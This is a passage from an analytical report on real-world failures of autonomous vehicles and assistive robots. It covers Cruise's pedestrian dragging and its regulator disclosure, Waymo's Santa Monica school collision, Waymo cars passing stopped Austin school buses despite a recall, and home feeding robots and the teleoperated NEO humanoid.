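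How Cruise's software labeled the pedestrian played no part in the dragging, because it responded to every struck object that wasn't a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian. That sensible precaution would have removed much of the danger from the changing labels in the Tempe crash. But the software did not have her location and had no way to keep representing a person who had disappeared beneath the bumper. A human driver can do this without a camera under the car, by reasoning that someone who was in front a moment ago and has not come out must still be there. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

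If the software had located her in front of the car, the car would have made an emergency stop instead of dragging her. A correct map might also have kept the car in place. Neither correction would have prevented the first impact or the wheel running over her. A fixed rule to stay put after hitting any person would have prevented the dragging without a better representation of the situation. When stopping is the safer choice is a general question of fallback design.

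The account of the collision that Cruise gave its regulators was also incomplete. An engineer posted at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved forward after the impact, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met federal and state officials that day. In its first meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the dragging over a poor internet connection, but nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof of an intent to deceive, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But the firm did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but covers none of GM's.

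The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then halted operations and faced several investigations, including one by the Justice Department (Carrier Management, 2024). According to Luu, Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems on 2 November because of the collision. It later replaced senior managers and cut staff.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

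The argument over a crash in Santa Monica is about what the car should have done before there was a child to detect. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school turned left onto 24th Street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue, went round the front of it and crossed the road quickly. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and a remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services.

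Waymo argues that the car reacted faster than a person could have. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) quotes the company's claims that the car detected the child immediately and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph. The figures come from Waymo, though, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

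The comparison also leaves out the most important question, which is whether the car should have slowed down before the girl appeared. A driver "in the same situation" is presumably one who was already doing about 17 mph at that point. An attentive driver might have slowed down well before then because of the school, the hour and the queue of cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation on 28 January, also mentions other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. NHTSA is asking whether the car showed appropriate caution in these conditions, how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether they keep to posted limits there, and how the car responded after the impact.

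NHTSA says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, says she left a queue of vehicles at a stop sign. A car that classed those vehicles as ordinary waiting traffic would have recognised the queue correctly but missed that children might get out of it, as they do near a school at half past eight. This would be the same kind of mismatch as recognising a burning vehicle and driving past it.

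It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software made that mistake. The car may have represented the drop-off correctly and treated 17 mph as cautious enough. NHTSA asked Waymo how it identifies and maps school zones and how it sets the speed limit in them, but the answers are blank in the public version of its reply.

A car that bases its caution only on the posted speed limit also has too coarse a picture of a school street. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one, but a child about to run out from between two cars is in the same danger in either zone. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, thinks the car was probably over the 15 mph limit moments earlier, because at 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But it had only just turned the corner and may still have been gaining speed, and NTSB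 has not published its speed inside the slower zone. Newton also reports that the investigators concluded the car did not behave recklessly, which goes further than their published account.

By Waymo's own figures, the car might have avoided hitting the girl if it had been going slightly slower. Under steady braking, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives 289 − 36 = 253, which is about 16 squared, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car completely from just under 16 mph. From 15 mph, it would have stopped slightly short of her, since a slower car also travels less far before the brakes take hold. The calculation is rough because the speeds are rounded and a slower car would have reached that spot later, when the girl would have been somewhere else.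 Even so, it makes it hard to call the collision unavoidable just because the car braked well.

Waymo can fairly reply that people often drive worse. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED, in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. Crawling past every gap between stationary vehicles in a city would also be impractical. That is a reason for the software to represent school drop-off as a distinct situation, so that the car can slow down for it without driving too slowly everywhere else.

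As of September 2026, NTSB had not determined a probable cause. The Straits Times' later article *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but reports no outcome. Waymo has defended the car's performance, and neither agency's published account describes any software change made because of the collision. On the day of the collision, NTSB also announced an investigation into Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

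## Why did robotaxis keep passing stopped school buses after a software fix?

When a school bus in the United States stops to let children on or off, its driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop sign. Every state requires other vehicles to stop for these signals. By mid-January 2026, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded 24 cases of Waymo's driverless cars passing buses that were displaying them. None of the cars hit anyone. Waymo had found a fault in its software in October 2025 and finished installing a fix in November, but the violations continued.

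### The fault that Waymo found

The first federal inquiry followed an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought it likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

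Waymo explained the fault in its 10 December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus now calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. They drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

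A driver who knows what a stop arm is for would not make this mistake. The arm stops traffic so that children can cross, and other vehicles don't need to clear the way for the bus.

The earliest case that Waymo attributes to the fault also dates from 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. It is unclear whether this was the Atlanta incident, in which the car stopped. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause, and on 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November. It stopped them from prioritising clearing the road over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals, and it included other changes to their behaviour around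 school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo owned all the cars and had finished installing the new software more than three weeks before it filed the report, so no car had to go to a garage. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November.

### What the fault did not explain

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district's letter to Waymo listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations came from Austin, at least seven of the district's cases lacked an explanation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025)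 reports six violations there since May, so Atlanta's cases apparently also started before the August release. The fault explains why violations became more common, but some cars were probably passing buses for other reasons before it appeared.

Some of the early evidence that the fix failed is weak. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district complained of five violations after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November that updates were in place. But the installation ran until 17 November, so those cars may still have had the old software. Unfinished installation cannot explain the later violations that FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

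In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. He also said that some of the cars did not stop at all before reaching a bus. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying software was updated* (2026) describes a video from 19 December in which a car appears to slow without fully stopping as an adult and a child cross in front of it.

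A car that never stops for a school bus may have the fault described in the recall, which also affected cars that were still slowing down, or it may have failed to recognise the bus's signals. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", so its engineers evidently thought recognition was worth checking.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

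Investigators have published a detailed account of only one violation after the software fix, in the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

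Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by on the Waymo car's right, and then a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, bringing the total to six vehicles.

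The recall had addressed cars that drove on because they calculated that they were blocking a bus. This car drove on after a person wrongly told it that there was no bus with active signals. The NTSB's account mentions no calculation about priority vehicles, so the car could have passed the bus even with the November correction working as Waymo intended.

The worker's answer was only part of the problem. A large bus was in front of the car in daylight, with strobing lights and two stop signs, yet the software still needed the worker's answer. The question also combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so it was unclear which one the worker's "No" referred to. The NTSB has not published what the worker saw. If the picture was a still frame, it could have caught the strobes between flashes. The traffic passing the bus could also have made it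 look as if nobody had to stop.

If the worker wrongly answers "No", the car drives through a place where children may be crossing, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes an empty car wait longer than it needs to. This is a good reason to require more evidence before accepting a "No", such as a second worker's answer or a check against the car's own detection of the stop arms. A second worker helps less if both look at the same poor picture, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

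### Later violations and the recall query

The district reported another violation two days later, involving a bus on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the day of the Santa Monica collision. On 25 March a Waymo car passed an Austin bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). The district had repeatedly asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running in the mornings and afternoons, and Waymo had refused.

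On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem it was meant to fix. NHTSA cites "a large number of reported incidents" and states that most of those it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the correction. The agency has not concluded that the correction failed. It will assess whether the correction was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents.

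Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, so the fix did not end the problem. This doesn't mean that the cars got worse. The fault was widespread for only about two months, while reports could accumulate for much longer afterwards. Waymo was also expanding, and a district that has publicly accused a company may look harder for its cars. The totals could help settle whether the cars got worse, but the published filing withholds them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

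Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times reported.

### A wrong meaning, a wrong ranking or a failed check

One explanation of the autumn violations is that the cars recognised the bus but represented its driver as wanting traffic to move, when the driver was deliberately stopping traffic. If so, the mismatch is of the same kind as in Waymo's example of the burning vehicle.

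Another explanation is that Waymo had ranked two rules in the wrong order. A car should stay out of the way of buses, and it should stay still for a school bus with its signals on. When these rules conflict, the car has to stay still, even if the bus driver wants it to move.

Waymo's recall report supports both explanations. It traces the cause to new predictions, which concern meaning, but describes a new ranking as the remedy. The cars probably would not have kept passing stopped buses without both errors. The ranking did no visible harm before August because the software rarely, if ever, calculated that a car was blocking a loading school bus. Once the new predictions made that result common, the cars moved forward because of the ranking.

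Changing the ranking was a sensible first repair because it keeps the car still even when the prediction is wrong. But the software may still predict that the driver of a loading school bus wants to get past, and any other behaviour that relies on this prediction could then go wrong too. The other changes in the November release may have corrected the predictions, but Waymo has not said so.

Neither explanation fits the January case well, because the car was unsure about the signals and the human check failed. Cars that never stopped may not have recognised the signals. The cars' records would differ depending on which explanation is right.

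| Explanation | What the records would contain | What would have kept the car still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong meaning | A school bus with active signals, and a prediction that it is about to move or needs the road clear | A correct prediction, even with the old ranking |
| Wrong ranking | A school bus with active signals, and a decision that clearing the road matters more than staying still | The new ranking, even with the old prediction |
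| Unrecognised signals | No school bus, or a school bus with its signals off | Better recognition of the lights and the stop arm |
| Failed human check | An uncertain reading of the signals, a question and a wrong answer | A correct answer, or a rule that one "No" is not enough |

By December 2025, NHTSA had asked Waymo for most of this evidence in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency requested the software version for every incident, the time the car called for remote help, and any video of the remote assistance. It also requested the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, synchronized with the camera footage. Finally, it asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, and what criteria the software or a remote worker may use to decide that a car can pass one.

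An engineer could also replay each recorded encounter, changing one part of the software at a time. If the car stays still with the new ranking and the old predictions, the new ranking alone would have prevented that violation. If it still drives on, something else caused the violation. For the January case, Waymo could show the same pictures to other remote workers who don't know what happened. If many of them also answered "No", the pictures or the question would be the problem. If almost none did, the worker probably made a mistake.

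### How many clean encounters would prove a fix?

Estimating how often the corrected software fails would require counting its encounters with stopped school buses, even if the old violations were fully explained. If a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus in a fraction *p* of its encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Now suppose Waymo observes *n* clean encounters and no failures. This doesn't prove that *p* is zero, because a low failure rate could easily produce the same run. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

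(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show that the cars fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. With one failure, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so Waymo would need about 4,700 encounters to show the same thing.

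Waymo's chief safety officer has said that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. He did not say how many thousands, or whether an encounter includes driving past a moving bus. If the figure were 3,000 a week, and all of them involved stopped buses with active signals, the bounds would take this long to reach:

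| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean encounters needed | Time at 3,000 a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 weeks |

At the same pace, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about three illegal passes every week, so Waymo should aim for a much lower rate. The December parking-lot test was too small to show a rate that low. Even if each of the two cars had encountered a bus 30 times an hour for all four hours without a mistake, those 240 encounters would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 1 in 80.

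Independent encounters are also hard to get. If a car passes the same stop at the same time every morning, its hundredth clean encounter there adds little evidence to the first ninety-nine. The failures may be concentrated in unusual conditions, such as a bus at a side street or an uncommon pattern of lights. Three thousand encounters on ordinary streets could then include only a few that test the software under those conditions.

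### Why citations are not enough

Citations count only the failures that somebody noticed, whereas *n* counts every encounter with a stopped school bus, including those in which nothing went wrong. We therefore can't work out *n* from the number of citations, even when that number is zero. NHTSA recognised this in its December request, when it asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus.

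Citations also miss some failures. In Austin, police mail a citation to the car's owner only if a camera on the bus records the car and both a contractor's staff and the police judge that the video shows an offence. All 519 of the district's buses have these cameras, but buses elsewhere may not. The earliest case in Waymo's own account of the fault produced no citation.

Comparisons with human drivers are also weak without the number of school bus encounters for both groups. Waymo claimed that its November updates made its cars better than people around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). An Austin police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers with one citation did not get a second that semester, whereas Waymo had 24 violations. But Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, which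 meets far more buses than one person does. Its 24 violations are a tiny share of the more than 7,000 that the district had issued, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic, so this doesn't show that they are safer. The official does have a point about learning, since a company can correct all of its cars at once, which a city can't do with its drivers.

Citations can still roughly show whether the violation rate in one city has changed, as long as the cameras and the cars' exposure stay about the same. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 violations a week in Austin up to 20 November 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Five violations have known dates between the end of the installation and 14 January. That period contained roughly six weeks of school, excluding holidays, so the old rate would have produced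 about nine violations. Even if the rate had not changed, there was about a one-in-nine chance of seeing five or fewer. The data were therefore too limited to show that the fix had helped, although Waymo was already claiming "material improvement".

The months since March 2026 are much better evidence. If Waymo's statement is accurate, its cars went about 20 school weeks without a citation, while at the old rate Austin alone would have produced about 30. Applied to weeks instead of encounters, the rule of 3 gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the old rate. Something very probably improved, but the statement comes from Waymo, and the recall may not be the cause. Later software, better answers from remote workers, or less driving near school buses may also explain the change.

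### Why every release reopens the question

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same during all *n* encounters, but a new software release can change it. Before August 2025, Waymo's cars had the same instruction to keep out of the way of buses and had presumably waited correctly for a great many of them. That record became a poor guide to how they would behave when the company changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, even though the change was not specifically about school buses.

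Strictly, then, the count has to start again with each release, unless engineers can show that the change cannot affect how the car behaves around a stopped bus. That is difficult to show when one part of the software depends on the output of another. The clean record since March has the same limitation. Waymo finished installing another update, meant to improve how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic, on 6 November 2026, the day NHTSA opened its recall query, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The cars were therefore running earlier software when they encountered school buses in September.

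Frequent releases also limit what road experience can prove. The release that introduced the fault and the one that corrected it were only 11 weeks apart. At 3,000 encounters a week, that is just long enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to leave its software unchanged for almost two years. That would not be worthwhile, because the company would also have to withhold corrections for other dangers in the meantime.

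Waymo could make up part of the difference by replaying recorded encounters through each new release before it reaches the road. Stopped buses suit this method fairly well, because the bus and its signals do much the same thing whatever the car does. A large collection of recordings, with plenty of side streets and unusual lights, might well have caught the August fault. But it would contain only the kinds of encounter the cars had already met, and a replay cannot predict what a remote worker will answer.

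## What do assistive robots get wrong in people's homes?

Unlike a school bus's stop arm, which always means the same thing, an open mouth at a dinner table can mean that someone wants the next bite, is talking to a guest or is about to cough. A feeding robot has to tell these apart while working within centimetres of someone who may be unable to push it away. The best public evidence on how well robots do this comes from a few trials in which disabled people used them outside the laboratory.

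### What happened in the trials

The most detailed record is *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues. They fitted a robot arm with a fork, a camera and a force sensor, and gave users an app to control it. Six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with it on a university campus. One of them, Jonathan Ko, then used it at home. Nanavati explains in the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) that they left the laboratory because earlier studies had controlled everything about a meal except the component under test, and so missed the variety of real meals.

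In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested an arm that also offers drinks and wipes the user's mouth. In *Independence in the Home*, Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2023) took a different robot, an arm on a wheeled base called Stretch, to the home of Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia after a stroke and cannot speak. Evans steered it himself with head movements and one mouse button.

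| Trial | Users | Length | Result | Researchers' help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanavati and colleagues, on campus | 6 | One meal each | The robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts | 24 interventions |
| Nanavati and colleagues, at home | 1 | 5 days, 10 meals | Without manual control, the robot picked up at least 80% of bites in 5 meals and delivered at least 80% in 6 | Setting up, cutting food, monitoring the software |
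| Jenamani and colleagues, at home | 2 | 5 days, 6 meals | Both users finished their meals | "Few" interventions |
| Padmanabha and colleagues, at home | 1 | 7 days | The user completed all 17 runs of 8 set tasks, such as scratching an itch or raising the blinds | Resets in 4 runs |

Something went wrong in every campus meal. Users solved 47 problems themselves through the app, and researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move the plate, straighten the fork or restart the software. One man solved 22 of the 47, and many of his were probably pop-ups that kept covering his phone's screen. The other five users solved 25 problems themselves, and researchers solved 21 for them. In an ordinary home, a caregiver would have to step in where the researchers did. One of Ko's caregivers said that when Ko was in a rush, they had no time to set up the robot and fed him themselves.

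The home studies had very few users, and several were experienced research collaborators. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), one more person steered a mobile robot at home for 12 days, using a sleeve that detects muscle signals, and got faster with practice. Including that trial, the home studies reached at most five people in total. Evans had already used a feeding robot at home for three days in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), and he co-authored another home study of the Stretch, by Ranganeni and colleagues. Ko and both of the FEAST users co-authored the papers about their own trials. Experienced collaborators may notice faults that a beginner would miss, but they are also better at working around them.

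Trials this small can show little about safety. Even if nobody was harmed in the 16 meals that Ko and the FEAST users ate at home with a feeding robot, the rule of three from the school bus cases puts the true rate of harm at anything up to 3/16, or nearly one meal in five. The people who build an assistive robot also usually write the only public account of its mistakes, whereas cameras on Austin's buses recorded Waymo's failures independently of the company. Nanavati and colleagues did publish a timestamped log of their campus meals, which others can check.

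### One meal, step by step

Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot photographs the plate from above and sends the picture to the user's phone. The user taps a piece of food, the software proposes three outlines of it, and the user picks one. Because the user chooses each bite, the robot doesn't need to represent what the user feels like eating. At the start of a meal with FEAST, the user enters the order in which to eat the foods, such as finishing one before starting the next, and the software predicts each bite from that. If the user presses nothing for ten seconds, the robot goes ahead with the predicted bite.

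A silent user may be consenting, but may also be tired, full or still deciding. One man in the campus trial, who controlled his phone by voice, typically needed 22 seconds to select a bite. Users can lengthen FEAST's delay. A wrong guess at this stage does little harm because the robot asks for confirmation before it approaches the user's mouth.

On campus, picking up food was the robot's least reliable step. It used the same fork movement for almost everything because the researchers had paused its learning to keep its behaviour consistent. It picked up all 13 pieces of one user's grilled chicken but succeeded in only 4 of 17 attempts at another user's strawberries. At home, one of Ko's caregivers saw the robot pick up her carrots but not her courgettes, and concluded that the courgettes were too soft or too small. The robot had only a camera's view of the vegetables until the fork touched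 them, whereas a cook already knows how soft they are. Other misses came from a sensor fault that a better understanding of food would not have fixed. The robot's camera housing was damaged on the way to Ko's home, which shifted the camera's view, so the fork landed off-centre and food rolled away.

Then someone has to judge whether the user is ready for the next bite. Nanavati and colleagues analysed a video of a caregiver feeding Tyler Schrenk, who helped design their robot. The caregiver picked up the next bite while he chewed and had it ready as soon as he finished, about 15 seconds later. The robot cannot time bites this way, so by default it waits for the user to press a button. Users can also let it approach automatically once it detects a face at the expected distance, but they may still be coughing, talking or swallowing at that point. While designing the robot, Schrenk and the researchers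 listed 15 things that can go wrong during a meal, including coughing and getting drawn into conversation. The list does not show how often these problems occur.

The feeding robot FEAST waits for the user to open their mouth before feeding them. One of its two home users preferred a different signal in company, because talking would set off the standard one, and created a gesture that involves holding the mouth open for longer. *WAFFLE* (2025) supports this choice. When people ate alone, all 15 found the timing appropriate when an open mouth was the robot's cue. In company, only 11 of 15 did, while 13 were satisfied with a robot that fed them at fixed intervals. The difference between 11 and 13 could easily be chance, but the fall from 15 to 11 is what we would expect if conversation triggered the cue.

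The same study tried wearable sensors that detect chewing, so that the robot starts to feed when chewing subsides. This satisfied all 15 people when they ate alone and 13 when they ate with others. But the next bite could still arrive too soon for someone who swallows slowly, because swallowing comes after chewing. The sensors also don't detect that a guest has just asked the user a question. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that a robot feeding someone in company must also follow the conversation and the group's behaviour.

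The most worrying failures that Nanavati and colleagues observed in Ko's home happened when the robot moved food to his mouth. Reflections on his forehead made the software detect faces in the wrong places, until a caregiver put a cap on his head. In some lighting, face detection was so poor that he did not want the robot to approach by itself, because the fork might come near his eyes. He steered it himself instead, which took many separate commands. Eventually he found a starting position from which the arm had to turn only one joint, so a single button brought the food to his mouth. Despite many adjustments, he never got the robot to approach from below his eye line.

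FEAST's default method has a different weakness. The robot measures the position of the user's head once, then moves the fork to a set distance from the mouth. Because of this design, if the user has a spasm or turns to a guest after the measurement, the fork still goes to where the mouth was. Before the home trial, one interviewee worried about a similar problem, that the robot might try to feed them while they were looking away. The software does reject head positions outside the user's normal range, so the robot goes into a safe state if, for example, it mistakes a caregiver standing behind the user for the user.

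Last, the robot has to wait for the user to take the food before it withdraws. Nanavati and colleagues' robot can time its withdrawal automatically by comparing the camera's depth image with the shape of the bare fork. It withdraws once its estimate of the chance that there is food on the fork has stayed at 25% or less for three seconds. It therefore treats an empty fork as the end of the bite, but the fork is also empty if the food has fallen into the user's lap, and it is empty well before the user has swallowed.

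On campus, users themselves signaled the robot to withdraw, and two found this awkward. The man who used voice control could not give a command while he was chewing or while anyone was talking. The robot stayed at his mouth for about 30 seconds while he chewed, and then until the conversation paused. Ko had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick he operated with his mouth. The robot's software could represent such a device as an obstacle, but not as something he needed to reach.

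### When a spasm counts as a command

Evans's trial recorded a different kind of mistake, in which the robot responded to head movements he hadn't meant as commands. He controlled it through a sensor on a chin strap, which measured only the angle of his head. If he tilted or turned his head more than 10 degrees from its starting position, the robot moved, and larger angles made it move faster. It moved when he had a spasm, or when he looked around the room without first switching it to idle. When his legs shook in the wheelchair, the sensor's readings drifted. Padmanabha and colleagues suggest adding software that recognises unintended movements by their speed, since Evans tilted his head more slowly when he was steering.

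The mouse button had a similar flaw. At first, holding it down switched a grasping aid on or off. But Evans often clenched his hand when he had a spasm, coughed or saw the robot do something unexpected. At his suggestion, the researchers changed the software so that holding the button down stopped the robot. This made a reflexive clench safe, even though the system still could not tell a reflex from a command.

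The grasping aid used a crude representation of what he wanted. It treated the object nearest the gripper as the one he was reaching for, and helped less when two objects were almost equally near. In a small test, it cut the time he needed to fetch a can from about 11 minutes to just over 3, probably because he found it hard to judge depth from 10 feet away. But the researchers had typed in the names of the objects beforehand, so the test is weak evidence of how well the aid would work in a kitchen full of things that nobody has listed.

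### When the user cannot move away

Twice during the week, the robot nearly hit Evans, and he became nervous and froze. Both times, someone had to use the emergency stop. He controlled the robot with his head and thumb, so when he froze he couldn't move away or steer it away.

People who can move correct many of a robot's errors without thinking about it. If the fork stops slightly too far to the left, they lean left. FEAST's default method relies on this kind of movement, because the fork stops outside the mouth and the user leans forward to take the food. One of the two home users can do that, but the other has very little head and neck movement, so the robot has to place the food inside the mouth. An error of 2 centimetres would hardly matter to the first user, but it could push the fork into the second user's lip. The robot therefore has to estimate the mouth's position more accurately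 for the second user, who also has fewer ways to show that the estimate is wrong.

For this reason, FEAST tracks the head continuously when it feeds someone inside the mouth. Its arm gives way when something pushes against it, and its fork is designed to break at a weak point under too much force. Nanavati and colleagues' robot stops if the fork meets more than 1 newton of resistance (about the weight of a small apple) on its way to the face. These measures limit the harm when a robot misjudges where the mouth is, but they don't help a user who chokes because a gentle, well-aimed bite arrived too early.

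### Why one user's representation doesn't fit the next

Before building FEAST, Jenamani and colleagues showed videos of a feeding robot to 21 people who need help with eating and asked what they would want from it. They made 46 types of request, and often wanted opposite things. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it neared their head, while another, who has a tracheostomy, has to eat slowly. One wanted it to choose the bites during social meals, while another said that pressing a switch and waiting for something to happen would take away their sense of control.

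A speed setting can handle the first disagreement. Other differences are harder to handle because the same observation means different things for different people. Ten seconds without a button press may mean agreement from a touchscreen user but hesitation from a voice-control user. The original design for Evans's robot treated a clenched hand as a deliberate signal, but in practice the clenching was often involuntary. An earlier version of his head sensor relied on sideways tilts and spoken commands, but he cannot speak and can tilt his head only 17 degrees to the side.

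A robot that has learned what one person's signals mean can misinterpret the next person's, even if its sensors work perfectly. Bobu and colleagues' volunteers could probably share a representation because they had all heard in advance which features mattered, but people who need help with eating have no such list of features.

A robot's representation can also go out of date when it helps the same person every day. Ko spent some days in bed and others in his wheelchair, so the positions of his mouth, his plate and the robot kept changing. People in the FEAST interviews expected their needs to vary with their energy during the day and to change over the years as their conditions progressed.

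According to Jenamani and colleagues, who built FEAST, it can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' system. The comparison favours FEAST because its designers collected the requests before building the robot to meet them. It also covers only what each system can adjust, and teaching a robot a distinction that its designers never included is harder.

Some people may not want the robot, however well it fits them. On campus, users rated its usability from A+ to F. The F came from a man who could already feed himself with a 3D-printed tool that did much of what the robot did.

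### NEO and its remote operators

General-purpose humanoids would bring these problems into homes where no researcher is present. One of the first on sale is 1X's NEO. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and is meant for chores such as folding laundry, unloading the dishwasher and watering plants. But when The Wall Street Journal tested it for a day at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, NEO completed no task on its own, and a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled it throughout. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that it will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first.

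NEO's hands have since improved. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes new hands with touch sensing and force control, but says the robot still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. Touch sensors can keep it from crushing a half-full glass by the bed, but they cannot help it work out that the glass holds someone's medicine and should stay where it is.

If an owner wants NEO to do a task it doesn't know, they can book a session with a 1X employee, who controls the robot remotely and teaches it the task. The owner can set no-go zones and have faces blurred in the operator's video, but these settings don't block dangerous tasks, such as handling a pan of boiling water, in the rooms the robot can enter. A buyer would also need to know which tasks NEO refuses and whether an operator can override a refusal.

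An operator will recognise a pan of boiling water, but probably knows little about the people in the house. The operator also depends on what the cameras show, as did the remote worker who gave the Waymo car in Austin the wrong answer. By contrast, Ko's caregivers knew how he liked to eat, and the researchers in Evans's home could see him freeze. Blurring faces protects privacy, but it may hide an expression of fear or pain.

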